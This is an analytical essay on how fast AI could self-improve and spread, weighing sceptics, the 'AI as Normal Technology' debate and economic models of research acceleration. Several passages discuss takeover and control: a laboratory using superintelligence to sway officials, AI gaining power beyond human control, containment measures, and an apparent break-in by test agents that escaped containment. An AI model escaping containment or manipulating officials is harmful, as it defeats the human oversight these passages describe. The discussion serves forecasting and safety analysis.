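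According to *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh has suggested that an AI could improve itself endlessly and still gain only a limited amount in total. That is true, but the limit could be far above human ability. World population is finite, but it grew about fivefold after 1900, and an increase of that size in intelligence might be enough for a takeover.

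Thorstad argues that the prediction of an intelligence explosion is extraordinary and needs strong evidence, not that such an explosion is impossible. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed is evidence he did not have in 2024. But it covers one company and one year, and he doubted that fast growth would continue through many rounds of improvement.

### Language models as a dead end

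Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence. These models learn to predict the next fragment of text, and he argues that text contains too little about how the physical world behaves. In January 2022, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023, chatbots could correctly answer what happens to the object.

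LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate. If a model has a 0.1 percent chance of making an unrecoverable error with each fragment it writes, an answer of 1,000 fragments has a 37 percent chance of being right, and one of 10,000 fragments has a chance of less than one in 20,000. This would rule out long projects. But the calculation assumes that mistakes are permanent, and models can now run their code, detect failures and fix them. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering for a research project, which requires far more than 10,000 fragments.

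Gary Marcus made predictions that are easier to check. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet that, by 2029, AI would be unable to do most of these five things:

- follow a film and explain its characters and their motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

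Marcus has not lost, since the deadline is three years away, but his list looks much less safe than it did. Models can discuss a long novel in detail, and they have translated substantial proofs into checkable form, though they cannot yet do this for every proof. They write programs far longer than 10,000 lines, but the list requires "bug-free" code, a standard human programmers rarely meet. The kitchen task is the clearest remaining limit and the closest to LeCun's point about the physical world.

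Critics can fairly answer that progress came from methods other than predicting more text. Laboratories added training on checked answers, gave models tools and let them work through a problem before replying. Marcus had long said that text prediction would need help from other methods. The claim that language models alone are not enough may well be true, but it has not helped anyone predict when progress would stop, because companies kept adding whatever was missing.

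*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) states the sceptical case as of 30 November 2025. It reports "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion in sixty years and finds no point at which AI progress begins to speed up. The first claim still holds if it refers to AI that improves itself with no human help, since Amodei himself wrote a year later that models cannot yet do this. The second has not held up, because according to METR, Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster at about the time the article appeared.

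The article's evidence was weaker than it looked even then. El Louadi calculated the smooth line in its main graph from the growth in computing power rather than from test results. The formula always produces a smooth line, so the line could not have shown an acceleration. Another graph shows yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on AI rose steeply. But the best models were already scoring near 90 percent, so they had only about 10 points left to gain.

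The article's claim that humans had come up with every major new design for AI models has held up better. Automated systems have since produced small pieces of original research, but no company has publicly credited an AI with a design of that importance.

Deployed models also generally don't learn from experience. Training sets the numbers that make up a model, and using the model does not change them. An employee after six months in a job knows the customers and remembers last month's mistakes, but a model begins each task as it was when training ended, with only the notes and documents someone gives it. Good notes help a great deal, but much of what people learn at work is hard to write down.

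Models also need far more examples than people do. The forum post *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) calls this their main shortcoming, and points out that people born blind learn from far less data than a language model, even without visual experience. The post gives about a 50 percent chance that a model better than any human at AI research would still be unable to improve itself as far as its hardware allows, though it says its author is less confident of this than before. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) likewise argues that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence.

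Laboratories can partly work around both problems by training each new model, released every few months, on records of what earlier models did. Later models then benefit from that experience, even though no single model learns from its own. This works best on tasks where success can be checked automatically. An employee would learn faster than this, but a cycle of a few months is not slow on the timescale of a takeoff.

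### Weak and strong recursion

Some people at the laboratories also expect gradual progress. Dean Ball, who recently joined OpenAI and says he speaks only for himself, argued in November 2026 that people in the debate confuse two kinds of self-improvement. In weak recursion, a technology is important in making more and better versions of itself. Ironworkers used iron to make iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. Ball thinks this has never happened. Even people do not do this, since parents pass on knowledge to their children but do not design better brains for them.

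Ball accepts METR's report on Anthropic as good evidence of weak recursion but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that human researchers specified most of them, within goals set by managers. METR was confident that larger training runs did not explain the faster progress, but Ball points out that Anthropic's AI researchers also need computing power, and that the laboratories have bought vastly more of it. If that extra computing power sped up their work, the speed of the loop depends on how much the laboratories can afford. David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, also speaking for themselves, were sceptical of the METR result as well.

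Ball has an interest here, because he opposes bans on using AI to develop AI, and such a ban would hurt his employer. His distinction is still useful because it separates who directs the research from how much AI contributes to it.

Weak recursion could still be fast. Ball himself says it could bring faster progress over the next year or so than anyone has seen. Suppose human decisions take a tenth of the time in a research project, and AI does everything else almost instantly. People would still choose the goals and judge the results, but the project would go about ten times as fast.

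## The case that society absorbs AI slowly

Someone can expect very rapid progress inside AI laboratories and still think the rest of the world will take decades to change. A laboratory could make its research ten times as fast without changing how the nearest hospital treats its patients. The best-known argument for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call a technology normal if people and institutions largely decide how fast it spreads and what it does. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They say their argument holds even if progress in AI methods becomes arbitrarily fast.

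### From invention to everyday use

Their account has four steps, and a better model directly speeds up only the first. Invention produces a new method, such as the language model. Innovation turns the method into a product. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change the law. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an AI code editor as an example of a product and people building simple apps with it as an example of early adoption.

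Electricity shows how long the later steps can take. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric power barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little by electrifying their existing buildings. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around the production line, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained them. They had to learn this by experiment, in one industry after another.

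AI is adopted most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Errors like this are hard to find in complex models, and regulators of medical devices want evidence that developers have looked for them. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old.

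Caution also slows learning. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving allows more realistic tests and the tests supply better data. That process took more than twenty years because nobody could safely let cars that drove badly practise on millions of public roads. The danger is smaller in offices, but much of an organisation's knowledge is not written down. An AI may have to learn it separately in each firm, and some firms will not want to share their data.

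Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that when a machine takes over a task, the task becomes cheap, and people move to work that machines can't yet do. The set of valuable tasks keeps changing, so there may never be a single moment when AI automates most of the economy.

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* calls this delay the "diffusion gap" and defines it as the time between the arrival of AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and the date when AI actually does half of them. Narayanan and Kapoor's account suggests the gap would last decades.

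### Cautious users and eager ones

The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, replied in mid-2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the most eager ones will set the pace of adoption. A hospital has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff before it can use a sepsis tool, but a doctor can get a chatbot's opinion by typing a question. It cites one study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

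They also doubt that embarrassing failures deter people from using AI. In 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted obscene abuse for hours. After its owners briefly took it down, millions of people went back to asking it for facts.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025 in their newsletter, which they had renamed AI as Normal Technology. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, they wrote, but "deployment is not diffusion". Diffusion depends on how many people use the model, for how long and for what. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but had apparently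 only doubled that a year later.

The two figures for doctors do not necessarily conflict, because "clinical decisions" may cover much more than diagnosis. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that neither figure shows how much doctors' work has changed. Another of their examples is weaker evidence for slow adoption. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. OpenAI then released GPT-5, which switches to such a model automatically, and use of these models rose dramatically without users having to learn anything. So although some barriers to adoption are habits or laws that take years to change, others are product faults that a company can fix in one release.

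### Why a laboratory need not wait

AI 2027 gives a stronger reply, that a takeoff needs only a few adopters. In its scenario, the most important are the AI laboratories, the government and the military. The laboratories face little regulation, know how to use AI better than anyone, and already give their own staff the latest models. If AI research is the work that speeds up AI, hospitals that are slow to adopt AI do not delay the takeoff. A laboratory that reached superintelligence this way could then use it against the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut bureaucracy.

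Governments might remove barriers to AI without any such influence. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China each fear the other will get ahead, so they create special economic zones that free AI projects from some of the usual obstacles. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by dkalish, describes a May 2025 debate between Kapoor and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Lifland granted that Kapoor's slower future was plausible, but he thought it much more likely that AI would keep advancing at its recent pace and soon do remote work far faster than a person.

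Governments and the public have also put up obstacles to AI so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. Rivalry with China gives officials a reason to remove rules for AI companies, but they also have reason to add rules because they fear what the models can do.

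The military is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to answer because they leave it out, on the grounds that military AI involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. By mid-2025 the Defense Department had signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that recursive self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because an AI cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. They still hold this position, but they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement is achieved. The footnote fits poorly with the claim that their argument holds however fast AI methods improve, because if a development in the laboratory would make the thesis less likely, it matters how quickly that development comes.

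### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the idea that a far more intelligent AI would automatically dominate people. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have far more of it than their distant ancestors, although their brains and bodies are much the same, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool, so they compare AI alone with people using AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent.

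They predict from this comparison that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Fast calculation gives a machine a decisive advantage in chess, but they think much of the error in forecasting comes from chance, so extra calculation soon stops helping.

The AI Futures Project answers with a joke paper from 2017, which uses the usual objections to superintelligence to prove that no machine can be larger than a human. A jumbo jet is bigger than a person even though size, like intelligence, has no single measure and some comparisons are unclear, such as a snake that is longer than a person but thinner. Similarly, we can recognise a very large difference in intelligence even if similar minds are hard to rank. This is a fair reply to the claim that superintelligence makes no sense, but it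 does not show that an AI could turn intelligence into power.

More capable AI systems might gain more power, and that power might lead to a loss of human control. People who fear superintelligence usually assume nobody can stop more capable systems from gaining power, so they work on giving those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would let capability grow but limit the power, with methods engineers already use. An operator can give a program access only to what its task requires, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible and install a circuit breaker that stops it automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of supervision. Lifland told Kapoor that such jobs would last only briefly, until AI became better than people at supervising AI.

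Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will help. Among the companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo was the most careful and has done best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But customers can punish a careless company only after an accident, so market forces offer little protection if a single accident is catastrophic.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without solving alignment did not seem particularly hard. The Hugging Face break-in ten months later is evidence against that, since OpenAI had strong reason to contain agents it was testing on cyberattacks. Even if control is possible in principle, it can fail because a company in a hurry skips an obvious precaution.

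### What the two sides agreed in writing

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint statement by the two sides, published in Asterisk in November 2025. Much of it concerns "strong AGI", defined as AI that can learn, adapt, act on its own and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and so do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. The two sides agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all. Displaced workers could no longer move to new tasks, because the AI would adapt to those tasks better than they could.

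They disagree about where strong AGI could come from. Narayanan and Kapoor think no company can develop it in a laboratory, because an AI would have to learn from repeated contact with the real world, which takes time. Their argument is therefore partly about capability. If AI needs experience of hospitals and law firms before it can do the work done there, slow adoption will also slow the growth of its abilities.

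AI 2027 replies that people do not need twenty years of data to learn to drive, since teenagers learn in a few months of occasional practice. If AI could learn from as few examples, the feedback would no longer take decades, and according to AI 2027, there is no reason to assume that it never will. But AI 2027 does not show when AI will be able to do this, and that determines whether the feedback takes months or decades.

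Both sides thought AI might outscore human experts on nearly every existing test by 2027 or 2028 and still sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 side agreed "only barely".

Some of the shared forecasts already look doubtful. In the statement, both sides predict that before strong AGI, automating parts of AI research will speed up progress, but not dramatically. METR found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, which some people would call dramatic. Both sides also predict that in early 2029 AI will not be able to discover new science independently. An automated system has already written a peer-reviewed workshop paper, though such a paper may contain only a minor discovery. Still, both sides, including the one known for expecting fast progress, may have underestimated how quickly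 AI would change research while being right about daily life.

They also agreed that present AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. Both sides thought developers should disclose their safety measures, auditors should test the models, and governments should hire people who understand AI. Both also think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect one, but they think secrecy would prevent the public oversight their own approach relies on.

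In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), oliviahelens suggests that *AI as Normal Technology* is popular mainly because people, herself included, would like it to be true. That wish does not make the essay wrong, just as the laboratories' interest in predicting a takeoff does not make their predictions wrong.

### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish two kinds of capability to show how both sides could be partly right. Narrow capability is skill at improving AI algorithms, and broad capability is usefulness across the economy. Only narrow capability has to improve for AI to speed up its own development. A model that was brilliant at AI research but useless in a hospital could still help build a better AI researcher.

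Narrow capability might improve faster because its results are easier to check. A program that makes training cheaper either works or doesn't, and a computer can test thousands of versions. The same is true of much of mathematics and programming, so progress could be fast there too. Nobody can score a legal strategy or a hospital's new rota in the same way. Models may also lack data on such work, and better algorithms might not make up for the shortage.

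The economists express this by asking how much broad capability increases when algorithms become more efficient, and whether that increase shrinks with each further gain in efficiency. Suppose each doubling of efficiency doubles a model's skill at AI research. The first doubling also raises its broad capability by 10 percent, the second by 5 percent, the third by 2.5 percent, and each later one by half as much as the one before. After ten doublings, the model is about a thousand times better at AI research, but its broad capability has risen by only about 21 percent, and further doublings would add almost nothing. The numbers are invented, but they show how AI research could accelerate with little effect on the economy.

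Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. They expect it might solve old problems in mathematics and help find new materials, while less tidy fields move slowly. They admit that separating narrow from broad capability so cleanly is a strong simplification. A system pursuing better test scores might discover how to learn from very few examples, and broad capability could then rise quickly too. Whether the two kinds of capability stay separate therefore depends heavily on how soon a person or an AI makes this discovery, which AI 2027 also relies on.

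Rapid progress in a narrow area could be dangerous even if broad capability grew slowly. Hacking would suit a narrow system well because an attack either succeeds or fails. A laboratory or government with such a system could gain a great deal of power before there was any unusual change in national output.

### What the adoption figures show

The best evidence that society absorbs AI slowly is how little most people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. That looked faster than the spread of the personal computer, since generative AI had been on the mass market for two years and the computer had reached 20 percent of adults after three. But most people used AI rarely, and it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour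 productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent. Those figures imply that AI made each hour of use about 25 percent more productive, a large gain over very few hours. The comparison with computers is also uneven, because computers were expensive and a chatbot could be free.

In a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues, reported by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years, which together imply slightly fewer workers. By Christiano's test, even a slow takeoff requires output to grow by 19 percent a year. However, the survey records what executives believe, and they may not notice that staff finish some jobs sooner. The past three years also include a long period when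 models were much weaker.

Revenue growth suggests faster absorption. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the laboratories' revenue roughly triples each year, with Anthropic as an exception. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing by 45 percent a quarter, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, it would more than quadruple in a year. People who pay for a product probably find it useful, and they may value it at much more than the price. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used online experiments to measure how much money people would accept to give up chatbots, and found that the benefit to users was substantially larger than the companies' revenue.

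These findings are compatible because the revenue is growing fast from a small base. Anthropic's revenue, at about $67 billion a year, is less than a tenth of 1 percent of world output. If it tripled every year, it would pass $16 trillion in five years, more than a tenth of current world output. So either the growth will slow a great deal by about 2031, or the economy will have changed so much that every executive will notice. Revenue also shows only that customers are buying AI, and firms may pay for it for years before they learn to reorganise around it, as factory owners did with electricity.

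On balance, the figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy so far. Many people have tried AI, fewer use it for much of their work, and most firms report no effect on their results. The figures do not show that this will continue if AI can do whole jobs, because no such AI was available to the people surveyed.

These figures are even weaker evidence about the speed of research inside the laboratories. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers, out of a world workforce of billions. If all of those researchers became ten times as productive, the change would not show up in a survey of 5,000 executives. It might eventually raise output through better products, but only after the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. One would expect low adoption elsewhere whether or not the laboratories were speeding up.

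Slow adoption can still hold a laboratory back by limiting its funds. technologik, in *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that laboratories must eventually justify the enormous cost of training, largely through sales to customers. The essay quotes Amodei as saying that part of him wondered whether revenue would keep growing tenfold, but that he could not buy $1 trillion of computing power a year in 2027 because being wrong by a single year would bankrupt the company. For now, investors betting on future sales pay for much of the laboratories' spending. If sales disappointed, Anthropic's reserves would sustain its research for a while, but it has committed to buying computing power worth about six times those reserves.

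## When AI research speeds itself up: the growth condition and the bottlenecks

A laboratory that can pay for its research does not have to wait for hospitals and factories to change. Whether its progress would keep getting faster depends on whether extra research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, as the case for a fast takeoff assumes. In September 2026, nine economists, Cunningham and colleagues, turned that assumption into a condition that data could in principle settle. They ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it in too many senses.

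### The loop

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Jones's model, the flow of new ideas depends on how many researchers there are and how many ideas already exist. They apply this to algorithmic efficiency, which rises as a laboratory needs less computation to train a model of a given ability. Measured by the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

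Jones's equation for the efficiency that researchers add each year is:

yearly gain in *A* = *δ* × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here *A* is efficiency, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their productivity. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.7, for example, twice as many researchers make only about 1.6 times as much progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

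The exponent on *A* is an elasticity, the percentage change in the yearly gain in efficiency when efficiency rises by 1 percent. Suppose efficiency stands at 100 and a laboratory adds 50 in a year. When efficiency reaches 200, the laboratory has to add 100 a year to keep efficiency growing by 50 percent. Holding the growth rate steady therefore requires the yearly gain to rise in proportion to efficiency, which is an elasticity of 1. Economists have found elasticities well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. Studies of software and AI algorithms suggest that past ideas alone do not give an elasticity above 1 in those fields either.

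AI adds a second route from old ideas to new ones. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same computing power, and the more capable model helps to find the next improvement. To get the strength of this loop, one multiplies its two steps. If 1 percent more efficiency makes a model 0.5 percent more capable, and 1 percent more capability adds 0.8 percent to the yearly gain, the loop contributes 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues add that to the direct effect of past ideas:

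total elasticity = direct effect of efficiency + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research)

Acceleration sustains itself when the total exceeds 1. If the direct effect in the example is 0.5, the total is 0.9 and progress slows down. If later models help researchers twice as much, the loop contributes 0.8, the total is 1.3 and progress speeds up.

Small differences in the total have a larger effect on the growth rate as efficiency rises. After a tenfold rise in efficiency, a total of 0.8 multiplies the growth rate by about 0.63, a total of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a total of 1.2 multiplies it by about 1.58. A laboratory whose efficiency initially grew by 50 percent a year would then see it grow by about 32, 50 or 79 percent a year, respectively.

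In this model, machines that can design better machines need not cause an intelligence explosion, although I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow. Progress at a laboratory with no human researchers would still slow down if its total elasticity were 0.8.

### The estimate from public data

Nobody has measured these elasticities directly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore rearrange the condition into three factors for which they can find at least some public data:

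return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the long-run percentage gain in efficiency from 1 percent more research effort. One estimate from 2024 is that efficiency triples every year. Research effort grew at about the same rate, since staff numbers at the leading laboratories rose two- to threefold a year and the world's supply of AI chips rose about 3.3-fold. If efficiency and effort grow equally fast, the return is 1. This figure already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, because the laboratories needed the extra effort to keep efficiency growing at a steady rate.

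To estimate how efficiency affects capability, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. Models trained with ten times as much computation have scored about 15 points higher. Cunningham and colleagues assume that an efficiency gain from better algorithms raises the score as much as an equal increase in computation, which would mean that one more point requires about 15 percent more efficiency.

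These two factors give the threshold. With a return of 1, a laboratory needs 15 percent more research effort to raise efficiency by 15 percent and gain one ECI point. If the more capable model then makes the laboratory's research 15 percent more productive, that gain supplies the extra effort needed for the next point. Progress accelerates if the gain is above 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, Anthropic would have had to become 15 percent more productive at research by switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8.

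There is little data on the remaining factor, how much a more capable model adds to research. For a rough estimate, the economists start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

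There are good reasons to think 9 percent is too high. Cunningham and colleagues themselves consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. In another survey, technical workers put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent a point. Research also speeds up less than engineers do, because experiments need computing power as well as labour. If the two matter equally, as Cotra assumed in her extrapolation, making engineers four times as productive only doubles the research effort, which is about 4 percent a point.

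However, an average over 16 points can hide a sharp rise at the end. Suppose each of the first ten points made research 5 percent more productive. For the overall gain to be fourfold, each of the last six must have added about 16 percent, so the laboratory would already have crossed the threshold. The 5 percent is hypothetical, but the economists do think the effect is growing, and that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

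The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. They also cite a figure of tenfold efficiency growth a year. If research inputs still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. A third figure, for small models, is only 1.5-fold a year, which would raise the threshold to more than 40 percent. Research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold a year since laboratories began running many coding agents, which would also raise the threshold.

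Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate how much capability adds to research, by asking how many extra copies of a model would be worth as much as a better model. Older data imply that one ECI point is worth 15 to 30 percent more copies. The gain in research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget that a laboratory spends on running AI researchers, since a company that spends well will spend most on the inputs that contribute most. Even at 30 percent, the budget share would have to reach about half before a point added 15 percent to research effort. No laboratory publishes that share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started below 1 percent.

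Two of the nine, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, wrote in a note for METR that the calibration is "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The low estimates of how much AI helps research support the view that the loop was not yet strong enough in September 2026, but 9 percent and 15 percent are too uncertain for the difference between them to be strong evidence.

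### Work that AI does not speed up

An elasticity can also fall as AI improves. Suppose AI makes 90 percent of research run 100 times faster and does not speed up the other 10 percent. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 10.9, which is about nine times faster, and 10 of those days go to the part that AI does not speed up.

If AI then becomes another ten times faster at its part, the project goes from 9.2 to only 9.9 times its original speed. At the start, speeding up that part by 1 percent made the whole project 0.9 percent faster, but once AI works 100 times faster, the same improvement adds less than 0.1 percent. A bottleneck can therefore bring the total elasticity below 1 after an acceleration has begun. A laboratory could get past the bottleneck by automating more of the work. If only 1 percent of the research stayed at its old speed and AI did the rest 100 times faster, the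 whole project would run about 50 times faster.

Human judgement, which Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked, may be part of the work that stays slow. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI-generated research ideas got high ratings compared with people's, and another that found weaknesses in both judgement and execution. Both results can be right, because an idea that impresses a reviewer may still fail in testing.

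Checking results can also take a long time. A quick test can show whether a new program makes a chip do the same calculation faster, but showing that a new model design is better may take a large training run. AI will probably help most with improvements that are quick to check, and some of those can bring only limited gains. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, making better use of the chip can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which efficiency rises quickly wherever AI can help and then stalls until AI learns to help with the rest.

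An experiment with NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible, suggests how such a spurt might end. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent gain in speed. AI agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their gains levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, apparently because they had used up the ideas they could find. The returns to human labour shrank more slowly. This is direct evidence of diminishing returns, but the curve for the agents comes from a single run, and a more capable model might find ideas that these agents missed.

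Data could be another bottleneck. Beren Millidge, a researcher whom the economists cite, argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Companies can gain from filtering bad text out of their training data only once, but they can keep producing new exercises for later stages of training, and AI can help write them. A shortage of data would therefore probably hold back broad capability more than the narrow skill of improving algorithms.

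A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips might also get less from each new algorithm. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run. The remaining changes made training only 2.6 times as efficient. If future inventions also help only in ever larger runs, an automated laboratory could invent excellent methods but have too few chips to use them. But laboratories may have looked for such methods because their supply of chips was growing. With a fixed supply, they would have reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

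### Whether labour can replace computing power

Computing power for experiments may be the most important bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10 percent to the final training of its models. If automated researchers had to wait for the same machines, they might compensate by designing better experiments and testing ideas on small models first.

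Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. If labour and computing power start out equally important in a laboratory, and its labour force grows a millionfold while its number of chips stays the same, the increase in research output depends on this elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, output can only double, because the shortage of chips limits it. With an elasticity of 1, which Cotra assumed, output rises 1,000-fold, and with an elasticity of 2, it rises about 250,000-fold.

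Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this number from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, so if it can easily replace labour, the companies should have bought much more of it per employee. Their research computing power per employee rose 2.58 percent for each 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of computing. On this estimate, labour and computing power are good substitutes, and better software alone might be enough for an intelligence explosion.

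Their alternative calculation gives the opposite answer. It assumes that researchers have to test new methods on models nearly as large as the best ones, so the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run. These experiments get more expensive as models grow. The estimated elasticity of substitution is then about −0.1, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without running more experiments does not speed up research.

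In that case, an explosion could happen only if past ideas made new ones so much easier to find that a fixed human staff could set it off without any AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. Their two calculations use the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, but lead to opposite conclusions about whether an explosion could happen.

The data are too weak to show which is right. The staff figures include people who do no research. The authors also had no record of how much computing power each company used for research, so they set it at one-third of the amount used for training, for every company and every year. This especially weakens the second calculation, because the number of near-frontier experiments is the ratio of research to training computing power, which they had in effect assumed never changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill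 and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Forethought answers the worry about experiments by arguing that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory with fixed hardware can run more and more of them. Whitfill and Wu explain that this may fail if the laboratory uses better algorithms to train a more powerful model, because near-frontier experiments then become more demanding in the same proportion and the number it can run stays the same. Forethought's answer works only if small experiments remain a good guide to what happens in large models.

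One could settle the matter by giving research teams random amounts of staff and computing power and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this and the much cheaper option of asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR found few bottlenecks so far, but a laboratory that has doubled its pace may not yet have reached those that would limit it at ten times the pace.

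Outside the model, computing power grows. The world's supply of AI chips doubles about every seven months, and more capable AI systems bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in a fuller version of their model, where it can push progress past the threshold even if research alone would not. They expect it to work more slowly than the loop inside the laboratory.

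### More copies or better researchers

Forethought's analysis starts at a later point than Cunningham and colleagues', when AI already does all the research. The laboratory's workforce then consists of copies of a model, so doubling the model's running efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many copies. Progress accelerates if each doubling of the total research done so far more than doubles efficiency.

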